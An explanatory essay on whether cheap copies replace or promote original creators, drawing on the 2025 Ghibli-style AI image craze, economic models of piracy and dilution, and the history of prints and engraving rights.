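# Does Cheap Imitation Replace or Promote Original Creators? Evidence from Prints, Piracy and Generative AI

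## What counts as a copy, and what it can do to the original

Whether cheap copies hurt the people whose work they copy is an old question in economics and law. Publishers asked it about pirated reprints, and record companies asked it about file sharing. The usual worry is the substitution effect, in which a buyer takes the copy instead of the original. Copies can also help the original by showing it to people who would never have come across it, some of whom then buy it. Economists call this the discovery effect, or sometimes the advertising effect. Copies and imitations can also do harm without taking any particular buyer from the original. If they multiply faster than demand grows, each work on the market gets less money or attention, which is called market dilution.

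Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request after training on existing works, has made it extremely cheap to copy a style. When OpenAI began selling its image model to software developers in April 2025, it charged roughly 2 to 19 cents for a square picture, depending on quality (OpenAI, *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, 2025). For that money, a customer can have a new picture in a style that took other people decades to develop. The public had seen the same model do this a month earlier.

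### The Studio Ghibli episode

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT that could draw pictures from written descriptions and redraw uploaded photographs. Users quickly found that it could redraw almost anything in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, describe a man in Germany who uploaded a photo of his cat, got back an image much like a cat from a Ghibli film, and thought about printing it for his wall. Others redrew family photos, famous memes and news pictures in the same style.

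The intellectual property scholar Andres Guadamuz, who writes the blog TechnoLlama, traces the craze to a Ghibli-style picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Altman posted with the launch. By March 27 the White House had posted a Ghibli-style image of a weeping woman whom immigration agents had arrested, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*. The following Monday, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, and the rush forced OpenAI to postpone opening the tool to everyone, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later counted more than 700 million images of every kind, not only Ghibli-style ones, from over 130 million users in the first week.

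OpenAI had anticipated some of the objections. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, describes a "conservative approach" under which the tool refuses requests for the style of a living artist. But the company told O'Brien and Parvini that it "permits broader studio styles," and it praised the fan pictures that resulted. This distinction is awkward for Ghibli, because the studio's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, was 84 and still working, and most people think of the look as his. But SoraNews24 (2025) points out that Ghibli has used 15 character designers over the years, and that Miyazaki has not been credited as one since the studio's early films. The Decoder also found that ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests anyway. It is unclear whether the rule still applies, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version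 of the tool, does not mention artists' styles.

Critics worried about Ghibli's reputation as much as its sales. The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its own products and did not care about artists' livelihoods. Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, said that the pictures treat Ghibli "so cheaply," a remark quoted at the start of *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). Guadamuz, a longtime fan, wondered whether "AI slop" might become synonymous with Ghibli, though he thought it unlikely. The threat to independent illustrators is more direct, because someone who wants an anime portrait of a cat might otherwise commission one.

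Audiense, a company that sells audience research, doubted the hopeful view that Ghibli-style AI pictures would work as free advertising and send a new generation to the films. It thought people aged 16 to 24 might enjoy the filter without becoming very attached to the films. Ghibli kept quiet for more than a year. Zotomayor (2026), in *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend*, reports that the producer Toshio Suzuki had expected people to get bored and thought that "it only takes a little knowledge to spot a fake." According to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*, the studio did not mind the trend so long as nobody made "a lot" of money from it.

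No study seems to have measured what the episode did to demand for Ghibli's films or for commissions from illustrators. The existing research measures what people said online. Benton, Choi and Luo (2025), in *An insult to life itself*, used a social media analytics tool to collect 129,000 posts about "Ghibli AI" from March 21 to April 8, 2025. Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by six or seven to one (the paper gives two figures that do not quite match), yet the emotion the software detected most often was joy. People may both disapprove of something and enjoy it, and neither reaction shows whether they bought a ticket to a Ghibli film.

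During the same week, the distributor GKIDS re-released Miyazaki's 1997 film *Princess Mononoke* in American IMAX theaters, where it took an estimated $4 million from 330 screens, according to Animation Magazine's *GKIDS’ 4K Re-Release of ‘Princess Mononoke’ Rules IMAX Theaters* (2025). A GKIDS executive suggested that audiences were showing how much they valued hand-drawn work. That may be right, or the memes may have reminded people that the film existed. But the re-release opened one day after the image tool launched, so GKIDS must have planned it beforehand. Nobody knows what the film would have earned in an ordinary week, so the ticket figure is weak evidence for either explanation.

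### Exact copies, imitations, counterfeits and licensed reproductions

The word "copy" covers several things that can affect an original in quite different ways.

An exact copy reproduces a particular work, as a pirated file of *Spirited Away* or a scan of a novel does. A licensed reproduction can be physically identical, but the rights holder has agreed to it and usually gets paid. Some rights holders give permission for free. Ghibli, for example, has put 400 stills from eight of its films online for anyone to download, according to SoraNews24. A buyer may have no way to tell which of two posters is licensed, but the studio can easily tell from its accounts.

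A stylistic imitation is a new work in the manner of an existing creator or genre that does not reproduce any one work. The German cat is an example, since no such cat appears in any Ghibli film. There is some evidence that AI-made Ghibli-style images in general are stylistic imitations too. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) listed the visual features of such images and matched them against a similar catalog of the studio's films. The matches were spread fairly evenly across the films, which the paper takes as a sign of broad stylistic resemblance rather than copying from a few examples. But the method compares descriptions of pictures, so it cannot show what the model relied on. One of the films with slightly more matches was *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya*, which SoraNews24 singles out as looking nothing like the popular idea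 of Ghibli.

A counterfeit is an exact copy or an imitation with a signature, logo or label that misidentifies its maker. An imitation can become a counterfeit without anyone intending it. May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT had been putting real cartoonists' names on imitation *New Yorker* cartoons, including Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" signature. The person who requested such a cartoon knows that ChatGPT made it, but someone who sees it reposted may not.

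Copyright law treats these cases very differently because it protects particular works but generally not styles. Guadamuz explains that the law covers the expression of an idea and leaves the idea itself free for others to use, and a style is closer to an idea. SoraNews24 reported that Hirohiko Nakahara, a Japanese education ministry official, told parliament in April 2025 that similarity of style alone would not infringe, though an image that resembled or relied on existing works might. *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, likewise says that the works embodying a style are protected but the style itself is not.

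The lawyer Josh Weigensberg told O'Brien and Parvini that what people call "style" is sometimes a set of specific elements, which one could find by comparing a still frame of *Howl's Moving Castle* with the AI's output. In LatamArte's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Art and Copyright*, the law professor Begoña González Otero argues that rules against unfair competition can also indirectly protect a highly recognizable style in Spain and the European Union. When a user converts a well-known photograph into a Ghibli-style picture, the photographer may have a better copyright claim than Ghibli. Guadamuz notes that the photographer has lost control of a particular work, whereas the studio has only had its style borrowed.

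Copyright protects characters more clearly than styles. In October 2025, CODA (2025), a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli among others (Fortune, 2025), wrote to OpenAI about its video generator, Sora 2. CODA complained that many of the videos closely resembled Japanese works and asked OpenAI not to train on members' material without permission. Whether the training was lawful is a separate question for the courts. OpenAI replied that it had set up guardrails to keep well-known characters out of videos unless their owners consented (Fortune, 2025). Like copyright law, OpenAI's rules allowed studio styles and restricted characters, but they went further than the law by also refusing the styles of living artists.

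### Three different questions about harm

People who argue about whether copying hurts creators are often answering different questions. Some ask how it affects sales of a given original, such as *Princess Mononoke* or a particular illustrator's drawings. Others ask how it affects the income of creators as a group. Still others ask how it affects the supply of new work, including how much people make and whether they keep making the kinds that audiences value.

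An invented example shows how imitation can promote one creator and replace the work of others. Suppose ten illustrators each draw 20 portraits a month at $100, earning $20,000 together. Users of a new free AI tool start imitating one of the ten, whose name spreads with the pictures. Some of those users then commission the illustrator, whose monthly commissions rise from 20 to 25. Some customers of the other nine use the free tool instead, and each of the nine drops to 12 portraits a month.

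Sales of the most imitated original have gone up by a quarter, but the group now sells 133 portraits instead of 200 and earns $13,300, about a third less. If users make 5,000 AI portraits a month, there are far more new pictures than before, but the ten illustrators are drawing fewer. Economists call this crowding out, when new competition reduces the output of incumbent creators, those already making and publishing work when it arrived. Researchers would conclude that imitation is good for artists if they looked only at the famous illustrator, or that creativity is booming if they looked only at the number of pictures.

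### How researchers try to measure the effect

The effects of copies on originals are hard to measure because popular works attract both more copies and more buyers. A hit film is pirated more than a flop and also sells more tickets, so a simple comparison would suggest that piracy helps films. Researchers have a few standard methods for dealing with this problem.

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people or works but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. A typical example is a court ruling that shuts down a pirate site in one country. The Ghibli craze partly fits this definition, since OpenAI presumably did not choose its launch date based on Japanese film revenues. But the craze coincided with a major re-release, and it mostly affected a studio that was already exceptionally well loved.

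Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event did not affect. Kim and colleagues, for example, compare illustrators on the Japanese art site Pixiv with comic artists, whose work an early image generator could not easily imitate because characters must look the same from panel to panel. To see the arithmetic, suppose (these numbers are made up) that illustrators went from 100 posts a week to 85 after the tool appeared, while comic artists went from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is

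(85 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −10 posts a week.

The method treats the five posts that comic artists lost as the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the tool appeared, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. If the tool also hurt comic artists, the estimate of its harm will be too small.

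When no clean comparison group exists, researchers can use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the amount of copying but can affect sales only through copying. Suppose the rush of new users had knocked out ChatGPT in some cities at random, and those cities made 40 fewer Ghibli-style images per thousand residents than the other cities and then rented two fewer Ghibli films per thousand. Dividing two by 40 gives an estimate that each image leads to 0.05 extra rentals. The comparison is fair because the outage has nothing to do with how much a city likes Miyazaki. But the estimate would be wrong if the outage also took down the streaming services that rent out films, because rentals would then fall for a reason unrelated to the images.

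These methods estimate what copying does to sellers or to output. Consumer surplus measures the benefit to buyers, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Suppose someone would pay up to $15 for an anime portrait of a cat. At $100 a commission, they buy nothing. With a free AI tool, they gain $15 of surplus, and no illustrator loses a sale. Now suppose someone else would pay up to $120 for a hand-drawn portrait and $90 for the AI version. Before the tool arrived, they bought the commission and had a surplus of $20. Afterwards they take the free picture, their surplus rises to $90, and an illustrator loses a $100 job. Copying can therefore leave consumers much better off while making creators poorer. Consumer surplus also counts only works that exist, so it leaves out any that illustrators would have made if they could have afforded to.

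## Why a copy can cost sales or bring them: the theory

The discovery and substitution effects pull in opposite directions, so what copying does to a creator's sales depends on which is larger:

change in sales = (people reached × share who go on to buy) − (existing buyers × share who switch to the copy)

The part before the minus sign is the discovery effect, and the part after it is the substitution effect. "People reached" covers only people who would not otherwise have come across the work, so it excludes longtime fans who see a copy.

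### A known creator and an obscure one

Suppose that copies of two creators' work each reach 20,000 new people, of whom 0.2% go on to buy an original, and that each creator loses 8% of existing buyers to the copies. One creator is well known and has 1,000 buyers, while the other has 50. The last two rows of the table cover the case where the copies carry no name, so that the people who see them cannot find the original. (All of these numbers are made up.)

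| | Existing buyers | Buyers lost | Buyers gained | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known creator | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Obscure creator | 50 | 4 | 40 | +36 |
| Known creator, no name on the copies | 1,000 | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Obscure creator, no name on the copies | 50 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

When the copies carry a name, they bring each creator 40 new buyers, but the known creator has far more existing buyers to lose. With these numbers the break-even point is 500 existing buyers, because losing 8% of them cancels out the 40 gained. Creators with fewer buyers gain from copying, and creators with more lose. If only 0.1% of the people reached bought, the break-even point would drop to 250.

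The example somewhat understates how much copies can help famous creators, because people copy their work more. If copies of the known creator's work reached 60,000 new people, they would bring in 120 buyers, more than the 80 lost. But the more famous a creator is, the harder it is to find 60,000 people who have never heard of them. ChatGPT users made many Ghibli-style pictures, and a lot of the people who saw them must have known the studio already.

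In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, a study of Google Books, which scans library books and makes their text searchable, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) set out two conditions for a free copy to increase sales of the original. The copy must be an imperfect substitute, and it must help people find things they did not know about. A scanned book can do both, because many people find it awkward to read a whole book on a screen, and a search for a phrase can turn up a book that nobody has opened for decades. A free scan of an obscure book should therefore mostly add purchases, while a scan of *The Wealth of Nations* should mostly replace them, since readers already know that it exists.

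Their framework also implies that a reader who discovers an author through a scan may buy that author's other books, including ones that Google never scanned. Readers at Harvard, whose library supplied the books in the study, already had librarians and a catalog to help them find books, so the scans should mostly replace borrowing there. A search tool that shows only short extracts should mostly help people discover books, because it doesn't show enough text to replace them. Publishers can use search too, and a small press may bring out a new edition of a forgotten title that it found this way.

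However, Liebowitz (2005), in *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy*, argues that discovery through copies, which he calls the exposure effect, can raise or lower sales, because people who can try things before buying make fewer mistakes. A listener who used to buy three albums to find one worth keeping may now buy just that one.

### Lower prices and lost income

The sales formula includes the number of buyers but not the price they pay. A creator can keep every buyer and still lose most of their income if the copy forces the price down.

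Belleflamme and Peitz's *Digital Piracy* (2010) surveys a family of models in which a single seller faces a cheap copy that is somewhat worse than the original. Suppose 1,000 people value a digital artwork at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each extra sale costs the artist nothing. The artist earns the most by charging $50, which brings in $25,000 from the 500 people who value the work at more than that. Now a free copy appears that everyone finds 80% as good. Someone who values the original at $100 can get $80 worth of enjoyment for free, so they will pay at most $20 for the original. The artist now earns the most by charging $10. The same 500 people buy, but the artist's income falls by 80%, to $5,000.

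Consumer surplus rises from $12,500 to $42,500, more than offsetting the artist's $20,000 loss. This is why economists often find that copying benefits society as a whole in the short run. The harm comes later, if the artist needed more than $5,000 to make the work.

Landes and Posner (1989) argue in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* that people make a new work only if they expect its sales, after the cost of producing the copies, to cover the cost of creating it. Because nobody knows in advance which works will succeed, income from the successful ones must also cover the cost of the failures. If a novel costs $10,000 to write and one in ten succeeds, the successful one must bring in $100,000. A copier can wait to see which novel sells and copy only that one, reducing the income needed to cover the cost of the other nine.

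Copying could make people better off now but leave them with fewer works to choose from later. Johnson (1985), in *The Economics of Copying*, compared a model in which the cost of copying varies from person to person with one in which people must first pay a fixed cost for the copying technology. According to Belleflamme and Peitz, Johnson's analysis shows that lower profits weaken the incentive to provide a variety of works.

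Landes and Posner argue that very strict protection might lead people to create less, because creators borrow characters, plots and chord progressions from earlier works and it would make this borrowing too expensive. They also see little harm in leaving techniques such as stream-of-consciousness writing or perspective in painting unprotected, because a technique is harder to copy well than a finished work. "It is easy to copy someone else's sonnet--but try writing one!" they write. They expected imitations of a technique to be costly, slow to appear and imperfect, which would give its inventor time to earn back some or all of the cost of developing it.

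### Market dilution

Creators can also lose income when nobody copies them. Suppose 100 novels share $100,000 of spending a year, or $1,000 each on average. If 100 new novels are published and the wider choice attracts enough extra readers to raise spending to $120,000, the average falls by 40%, to $600. It would have stayed at $1,000 only if spending had doubled too.

How much incumbent creators lose depends on what readers think of the new titles. If readers spread their money evenly, the old titles earn $60,000, down from $100,000. If readers mostly ignore the new titles, which earn only the additional $20,000, the old titles still earn $100,000. The average per title is $600 in both cases. A falling average is poor evidence that incumbents have lost income, so researchers need to track the older titles separately.

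Landes and Posner include the same effect in their account of copyright. The more competing works there are, past and present, the lower the demand for each one. In their model, this also limits how many works people create, because falling returns discourage new authors. But the limit holds only if new titles take a lot of time or money to make. Few people will keep spending a year on each novel for $600, but if someone can generate one for a few dollars, new titles can keep arriving long after average earnings have fallen below what a human author needs.

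### Charging for copies through the original

A seller who cannot stop people from copying may still make money from it. Liebowitz (1985), in *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, made this argument about academic journals. If people can photocopy articles at a library, the journal is worth more to the library, so the publisher can charge the library more. Economists call this indirect appropriability because the publisher earns money, through the library, from readers who never pay it anything.

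The evidence on journals was fairly good. Publishers began charging libraries more than individual subscribers soon after photocopiers became common in libraries, and the gap was widest for the journals that people copied most. Liebowitz concluded that photocopying had not harmed publishers. Libraries might have paid more anyway, since many people read each issue, but the timing and the link with copying both fit the theory.

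Twenty years later, Liebowitz complained that other economists had stretched the idea of indirect appropriability too far. For it to work, the value of the copies has to reach the person who buys the original. A library's budget reflects, at least loosely, what its users want, but a stranger who downloads a song gives nothing to the person who shared it.

The seller also needs a way to charge more for the originals that people copy. If all buyers make about the same number of copies, as when everyone who bought a CD in the 1990s taped it for the car, the seller can simply raise the price for everyone. This is harder if a few people do most of the copying. Suppose 99 people would pay $20 for a recording to use themselves, and one person would pay $1,000 because friends will chip in for copies. A seller who must charge everyone the same price does best at $20, earning $2,000 and getting nothing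 for the copies. A seller who can identify the heavy copier, as journal publishers could identify libraries, can charge that person $1,000 and earn $2,980 in total.

Waldman (2013), in *What Limits Indirect Appropriability?*, shows how easily competition can destroy this income. Suppose two people each value a song at $10, and a copy costs $1 to make. If the seller can credibly promise to sell only one, a buyer will pay up to $19, the $10 the song is worth to them plus the $9 profit from selling a copy to the other person. Without that promise, the seller and the buyer will compete for the remaining customer until the price falls to $1. Expecting this, the buyer will pay no more than $10. With many buyers, even the promise does not help much, because people selling copies undercut one another.

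Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Private Copying, Appropriability, and Optimal Copying Royalties*, also argue that the effects of copying depend on whether demand for originals reflects the value of the copies. Belleflamme and Peitz explain that in this model it does when each further copy costs more to make than the last. That may describe copying with a photocopier or among friends, but on the internet each further copy costs as little as the last.

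Some economists are more optimistic. In the early 2000s Boldrin and Levine argued that sellers could manage without copyright, because the price of the first copy could capture enough of the value of later ones. Liebowitz replied that they had assumed away the main difficulty, which is getting any of the copiers' money back to the original seller. There is a large international trade in counterfeit software, for example, but Microsoft gets essentially nothing from fake copies of Word.

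### When other people's copies change what the original is worth

Some products become more useful as more people use them, including people with pirated copies. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, found that a software company can sometimes make more money while charging less if it leaves its program unprotected. Takeyama (1994), in *The Welfare Implications of Unauthorized Reproduction of Intellectual Property*, found that copying can raise profits, and can make some people better off and nobody worse off, because it in effect lets the company treat different kinds of customers differently.

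Belleflamme and Peitz explain Takeyama's result with an example that can be put in dollars. Suppose a word processor has 1,000 potential professional users and 1,000 casual ones. Each professional values it at 10 cents for every person who uses it, or $200 if all 2,000 people use it and $100 if only the professionals do. Each casual user values it at 3 cents per user, or $60 if everyone uses it. Without piracy, the company should charge $60 and sell to everyone, earning $120,000, because selling only to professionals at $100 would bring in $100,000.

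Now suppose people can pirate a version that is 20% as good, perhaps because it comes without technical support. The casual users all pirate it, so the program still has 2,000 users. A professional could get $40 of value from the pirated version, so will pay up to $160 for the real one. The company sells only to professionals and earns $160,000, $40,000 more than without piracy.

This result depends on the copy being bad. If the pirated version were more than 40% as good as the original, professionals would pay less than $120, and the company would prefer a world without piracy. The result also depends on what the pirates would do if they couldn't copy. According to *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, Conner and Rumelt's result applies when protection mostly drives pirates away from the program rather than turning them into customers.

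Liebowitz doubts that music works this way. People may enjoy a song more because their friends are listening to it, but that benefit probably depends on how popular the song is compared with others. Copying that made one song more fashionable would make another less so, just as a newly popular nightclub draws customers away from other clubs. A study of one song at a time could therefore find that copying raises sales even if it doesn't raise them for the music industry as a whole. As of 2005, Liebowitz knew of no market in which anyone had shown that network effects outweighed substitution.

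A luxury good can become less valuable as more people use it. In *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, Grossman and Shapiro (1988) studied counterfeits that people knowingly buy for the prestige of the label, such as a "designer" handbag from a market stall. As fakes spread, the label impresses people less, and owners of genuine bags lose some of what they paid for. Buyers of fakes gain because they can have the status without paying for the quality.

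The sales formula leaves out this kind of loss, because it falls on people who never take the copy but stop wanting the original. If the known creator with 1,000 buyers lost another 5% of them in this way, the net loss would grow from 40 sales to 90. The argument applies only if people buy the original partly because others cannot have it. A paperback novel has little exclusivity to lose, while a signed print in an edition of 50 has a lot. (Some scholars argue that in fashion the loss of exclusivity actually helps designers, because it sends customers looking for next season's clothes, an idea known as the piracy paradox.)

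### Who should gain, who should lose, and what AI changes

Researchers can test many of these ideas. Copying should help little-known creators more than famous ones, as Qian (2011) found in *Counterfeiters* for the high-end lines of Chinese shoe brands. It should help most when the copy is clearly worse than the original, or when the creator also sells something nobody can copy, such as a concert seat. Well-known creators whose work has a close, cheap substitute should lose the most.

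The theory also suggests ways to find out why sales changed. If people are discovering a creator through copies, sales of that creator's uncopied works should rise too. If copying has only made one creator more fashionable, similar creators should lose sales at the same time. Dilution should reduce sales even of works that nobody has copied, most strongly in the categories where new titles are arriving fastest.

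Most of these theories grew out of photocopiers, cassettes, pirated software and fake handbags, so applying them to generative AI takes some guesswork. But several of the conditions they depend on seem not to hold when the people whose work was used to train an AI model are neither paid nor credited.

Generative AI most obviously weakens discovery. A scanned book has the author's name on the title page, but an AI-generated picture usually doesn't name the artists whose work the model learned from. The share of viewers who go on to buy an original must then be close to zero, as in the last two rows of the table. Prompts that name a creator are a partial exception. Someone who types "Studio Ghibli" already knows the studio, so only people who later see the picture with the name attached could discover it. An illustrator whose drawings helped a model learn what children's books generally look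 like will not be discovered even in this way.

Credit matters for income as well as sales. Landes and Posner note that authors who earn little in royalties can still profit from their reputation, as when a professor who publishes gets a higher salary, but this depends on norms against plagiarism to ensure that the right person gets the credit. Their argument about sonnets is also weaker now that an AI-generated picture costs a few cents, because imitations of a style are no longer expensive or slow to appear.

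Indirect appropriability fails if an AI company takes its training material from the internet for free, since the artist earns nothing however many pictures the model produces. But it could work for AI companies, which are more like libraries than file sharers because they are easy to identify, use originals heavily and earn money from using them. Rights holders could charge them more than they charge ordinary readers, provided they could refuse access to companies that did not pay. Proposals to pay creators for training data rest on much the same idea.

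Network effects might help a style that becomes a shared joke online, but would probably hurt other styles. A style may also lose prestige when anyone can use it for free. Guadamuz feared something similar for Ghibli.

Dilution would remain a problem even if AI companies paid and credited everyone whose work they used. A license fee would compensate the authors whose books trained the model, but the thousands of new titles people generated with it would compete with human novelists just as much as without the fee.

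## Prints, painted copies and licensed reproductions

Cheap copies of art existed for centuries before anyone pirated a song or scanned a book. Painters copied one another's work and their own, and engravers turned paintings into prints that far more people could afford. Historians have found many of the prices people paid for these copies. But the records rarely include a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how artists earned money from copies than of whether copies changed what the originals were worth.

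### Cheap paintings in Dutch cities

In 1608, dealers began bringing many cheap paintings from Antwerp to the cities of the Dutch Republic and selling them at auction. Sluijter (2009) describes the local painters' alarm in *On Brabant Rubbish, Economic Competition, Artistic Rivalry*. Amsterdam's painters told the city council that most of the imports were "poor copies," that buyers who knew little about art were overpaying for them, and that the whole country would soon fill with rubbish. Leiden's painters said they would be unable to support their families without a guild. Many cities restricted sales by outsiders, but dealers evaded the rules, for example by auctioning paintings under a local citizen's name.

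The painters feared both substitution and dilution, but the market grew greatly. According to figures by the art historian Marion Boers that Sluijter cites, the number of painters per thousand inhabitants in Haarlem rose about eightfold between 1605 and 1635.

Sluijter thinks the cheap imports caused some of this growth. Many immigrants from the southern Netherlands were used to covering their walls with paintings, and the imports let them do so in their new homes. Their Dutch neighbors picked up the habit. Young painters, many of them children of immigrants, then offered better pictures of the same subjects for not much more money. Esaias van de Velde, for example, kept costs down by painting landscapes quickly in thin paint.

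Sluijter's explanation is plausible but hard to prove. After 1615, the number of painters in Haarlem grew much faster than the number of gold- and silversmiths, so the growth wasn't just part of a general rise in luxury buying. But other causes may have contributed: a truce with Spain began in 1609, immigrants had been getting richer for two decades, and the new restrictions may have protected local painters a little. The figures also count painters rather than their earnings, and much of the growth came from newcomers, so we don't know whether the masters who complained in 1608 ended up better off.

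It is also unclear how many of the imports were copies, since guild members had good reason to call any cheap competitor a copyist. Sluijter looked at Amsterdam auction records from 1607 to 1613 and suspects that many of the cheapest biblical and mythological scenes were copies. But the landscapes, still lifes and peasant scenes could have been originals painted quickly.

Copies were common later in the century. According to *Is There a Market for Copies* (Benhamou and Ginsburgh, 1999), the economist John Michael Montias estimated that they may have made up half to three quarters of the landscapes and still lifes in Amsterdam household inventories from 1650 to 1669. Neil De Marchi and Hans Van Miegroet compared the values of originals and copies in the seventeenth-century Netherlands. *The Valuation of Copies for Chinese Artworks* (Oosterlinck, Radermecker and Song, 2023) reports that they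 found originals were worth roughly three times as much as copies, while Benhamou and Ginsburgh report that they found originals were worth at most three times as much.

Today's gap is often wider. Oosterlinck and colleagues cite research finding that works catalogued as a "copy after" an old master, or in the master's "manner," sell for up to 80% less than the master's own, a ratio of up to five to one. But we can't infer from either ratio how copies affected the price of originals. If originals are worth three times as much as copies, cheap copies could have lowered their price from five times as much, or raised it from twice as much by making the painter famous.

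### Hogarth and the right to sell a print

Cutting a picture into a metal plate takes a lot of skilled work, but each impression made from the plate is cheap. A rival could wait to see which prints sold and copy only those, the same problem that Landes and Posner describe for novels.

Pirates immediately copied the six prints of *A Harlot's Progress* by William Hogarth, the English painter and printmaker, which were in huge demand when they appeared in 1732, according to History Today's *Alderman Boydell*. Hogarth and other engravers lobbied Parliament, which passed the Engravers' Act (*An act for the encouragement of the arts of designing*) in 1735. The act opens with a complaint about print sellers who publish "base copies" without the inventor's consent. It gave people who designed and engraved a print the sole right to sell it for 14 years, provided that each copy showed the date of publication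 and the owner's name.

*History Today* credits the law with making independent engraving a profession that people could live on. Hogarth did earn a good living from later prints, but he was already popular, and nobody seems to have compared engravers' earnings before and after the law. Parliament eventually gave Hogarth's widow, Jane, a further 20 years of exclusive rights, according to *Jane Hogarth*.

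The law protected prints but not paintings. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*, quotes a judge who remarked in 1785 that different people could engrave the same picture, so long as they did not copy each other's engravings. A publisher named De Berenger paid the painter Philip Reinagle for the privilege of engraving two pictures. The engraver De Berenger hired made extra sketches of the paintings and used them to produce prints for a rival's magazine. De Berenger sued and lost in 1819, because the new prints were copied from the paintings rather than from De Berenger's prints.

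Painters nonetheless sold "engraving rights" for large sums. Deazley thinks this was possible because an engraver needed access to the painting, and because the law protected the authorized print once it was published. In 1853 the legal writer Blaine warned painters not to exhibit a picture before publishing the engraving, since they might lose their claim to the design. Paintings got their own copyright in 1862, lasting for the artist's life plus seven years.

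### What the right to copy was worth

Benjamin West's painting *The Death of General Wolfe* caused a sensation at the Royal Academy in London in 1771. Lord Grosvenor bought it for £400. West then painted at least five more versions, selling one to King George III for £350 and another to a German prince for £250. The king paid nearly as much as Grosvenor, so buyers evidently treated a second version by West differently from a copy by another painter.

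The engraving earned much more. The publisher John Boydell commissioned it from William Woollett, and according to the accounts Deazley collects, Woollett earned £7,000 and Boydell more than £15,000. West also received royalties, but the amount has never been made public.

The money from prints did not always go to the painter. In 1811 the British Institution, a private art society, paid West £3,150 for *Christ Healing the Sick*, an unprecedented price, and more than earned it back by selling engravings. John Martin, who often engraved his own paintings, claimed to have made over £21,000 from prints between 1826 and 1840. By mid-century, the right to engrave one of Edwin Landseer's paintings cost more than the painting.

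One such deal was for William Powell Frith's *The Derby Day*, a huge crowd scene at the races. In a contract dated February 1857, more than a year before the public saw the picture, the dealer Ernest Gambart agreed to pay Frith £1,800 to borrow the painting for four years so that he could have it engraved and exhibit it. A copy of the contract is in the National Gallery's *Dossier on Frith 'The Derby Day'*.

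Christie's gives a somewhat different figure, reporting that the collector Jacob Bell paid £1,500 for the painting and Gambart paid the same for the engraving copyright. This matches a June 1858 review in the *Art-Journal*, reprinted by Victorian Web, that put Frith's total for the picture and the copyright at about £3,000. The extra £300 in the contract may have been for the right to exhibit. Either way, Frith earned at least as much from selling the right to make copies as from selling the original.

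Gambart paid Frith £75 a month and the rest when he finished the picture, so the expected sales of prints helped support Frith while he was still painting the original. This is a clear case of copies encouraging someone to make new work.

Painters could also charge people to see the original, something engravers could not offer. John Singleton Copley reportedly made £5,000 from tickets to see *The Death of Chatham* in 1781. Frith's *The Railway Station* drew more than 21,000 people to a London gallery in seven weeks in 1862, according to Royal Holloway's *Painting and Copyright in the Nineteenth Century*. Visitors could often subscribe to the engraving on the spot (Delamaire and Slauter 2021, in *Law, Culture, and Industry*). The exhibition therefore advertised the print, which presumably reminded people of the exhibition.

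Selling the right to copy also moved the risk of piracy onto the buyer. Most of those who sued over artistic copyright in nineteenth-century England were publishers and dealers who had spent a lot on the rights, according to *The Scope of Artistic Copyright in Nineteenth-Century England*. By the time a pirated print appeared, the painter had often been paid.

These sums show that copies could be a good source of income, but not that prints made paintings more valuable. Gambart agreed on a price before any prints of *The Derby Day* existed, and Boydell had *Wolfe* engraved when it was already famous.

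### Making copies scarce again

Once a plate exists, the publisher is tempted to keep printing. In a made-up example, 100 collectors would each pay $50 for a print if they knew that only 100 existed, but $20 if there might be any number. The publisher promises to print only 100 and sells them for $5,000, then secretly prints another 200 and sells them for $20 each, earning $4,000 more. Collectors stop believing the publisher's promises, so the next edition of 100 brings in $2,000 instead of $5,000. Over two such editions, the publisher loses $6,000, more than the $4,000 it gained by breaking the promise.

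Publishers and artists found several ways to make the promise of a limited edition believable. They numbered each print, for example as the twelfth of 100. They canceled plates, usually by scoring lines across them, so that any later impression would show the damage. Artists also signed prints by hand, though Benhamou and Ginsburgh, citing Antony Griffiths of the British Museum, note that they did so only occasionally in the eighteenth century and more regularly after 1850.

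The Government Art Collection's print of *The Derby Day* has Frith's name in pencil and the stamp of the Printsellers' Association, a trade body that tracked how many of the best early impressions publishers issued. Edgar Degas went further and tried to make each print in an edition different from the others.

Scarcity of this kind depends on rules and trust, because nothing physical prevents more copies. The Rodin Museum in Paris, for example, may cast up to eight bronzes from each plaster that Auguste Rodin left, and it sells them as genuine Rodins. Benhamou and Ginsburgh note that these include sculptures Rodin never wanted cast. Buyers accept the bronzes partly because a legal limit keeps the number small. A hand signature can also lose its meaning, as when Salvador Dalí signed prints he had done nothing else to make.

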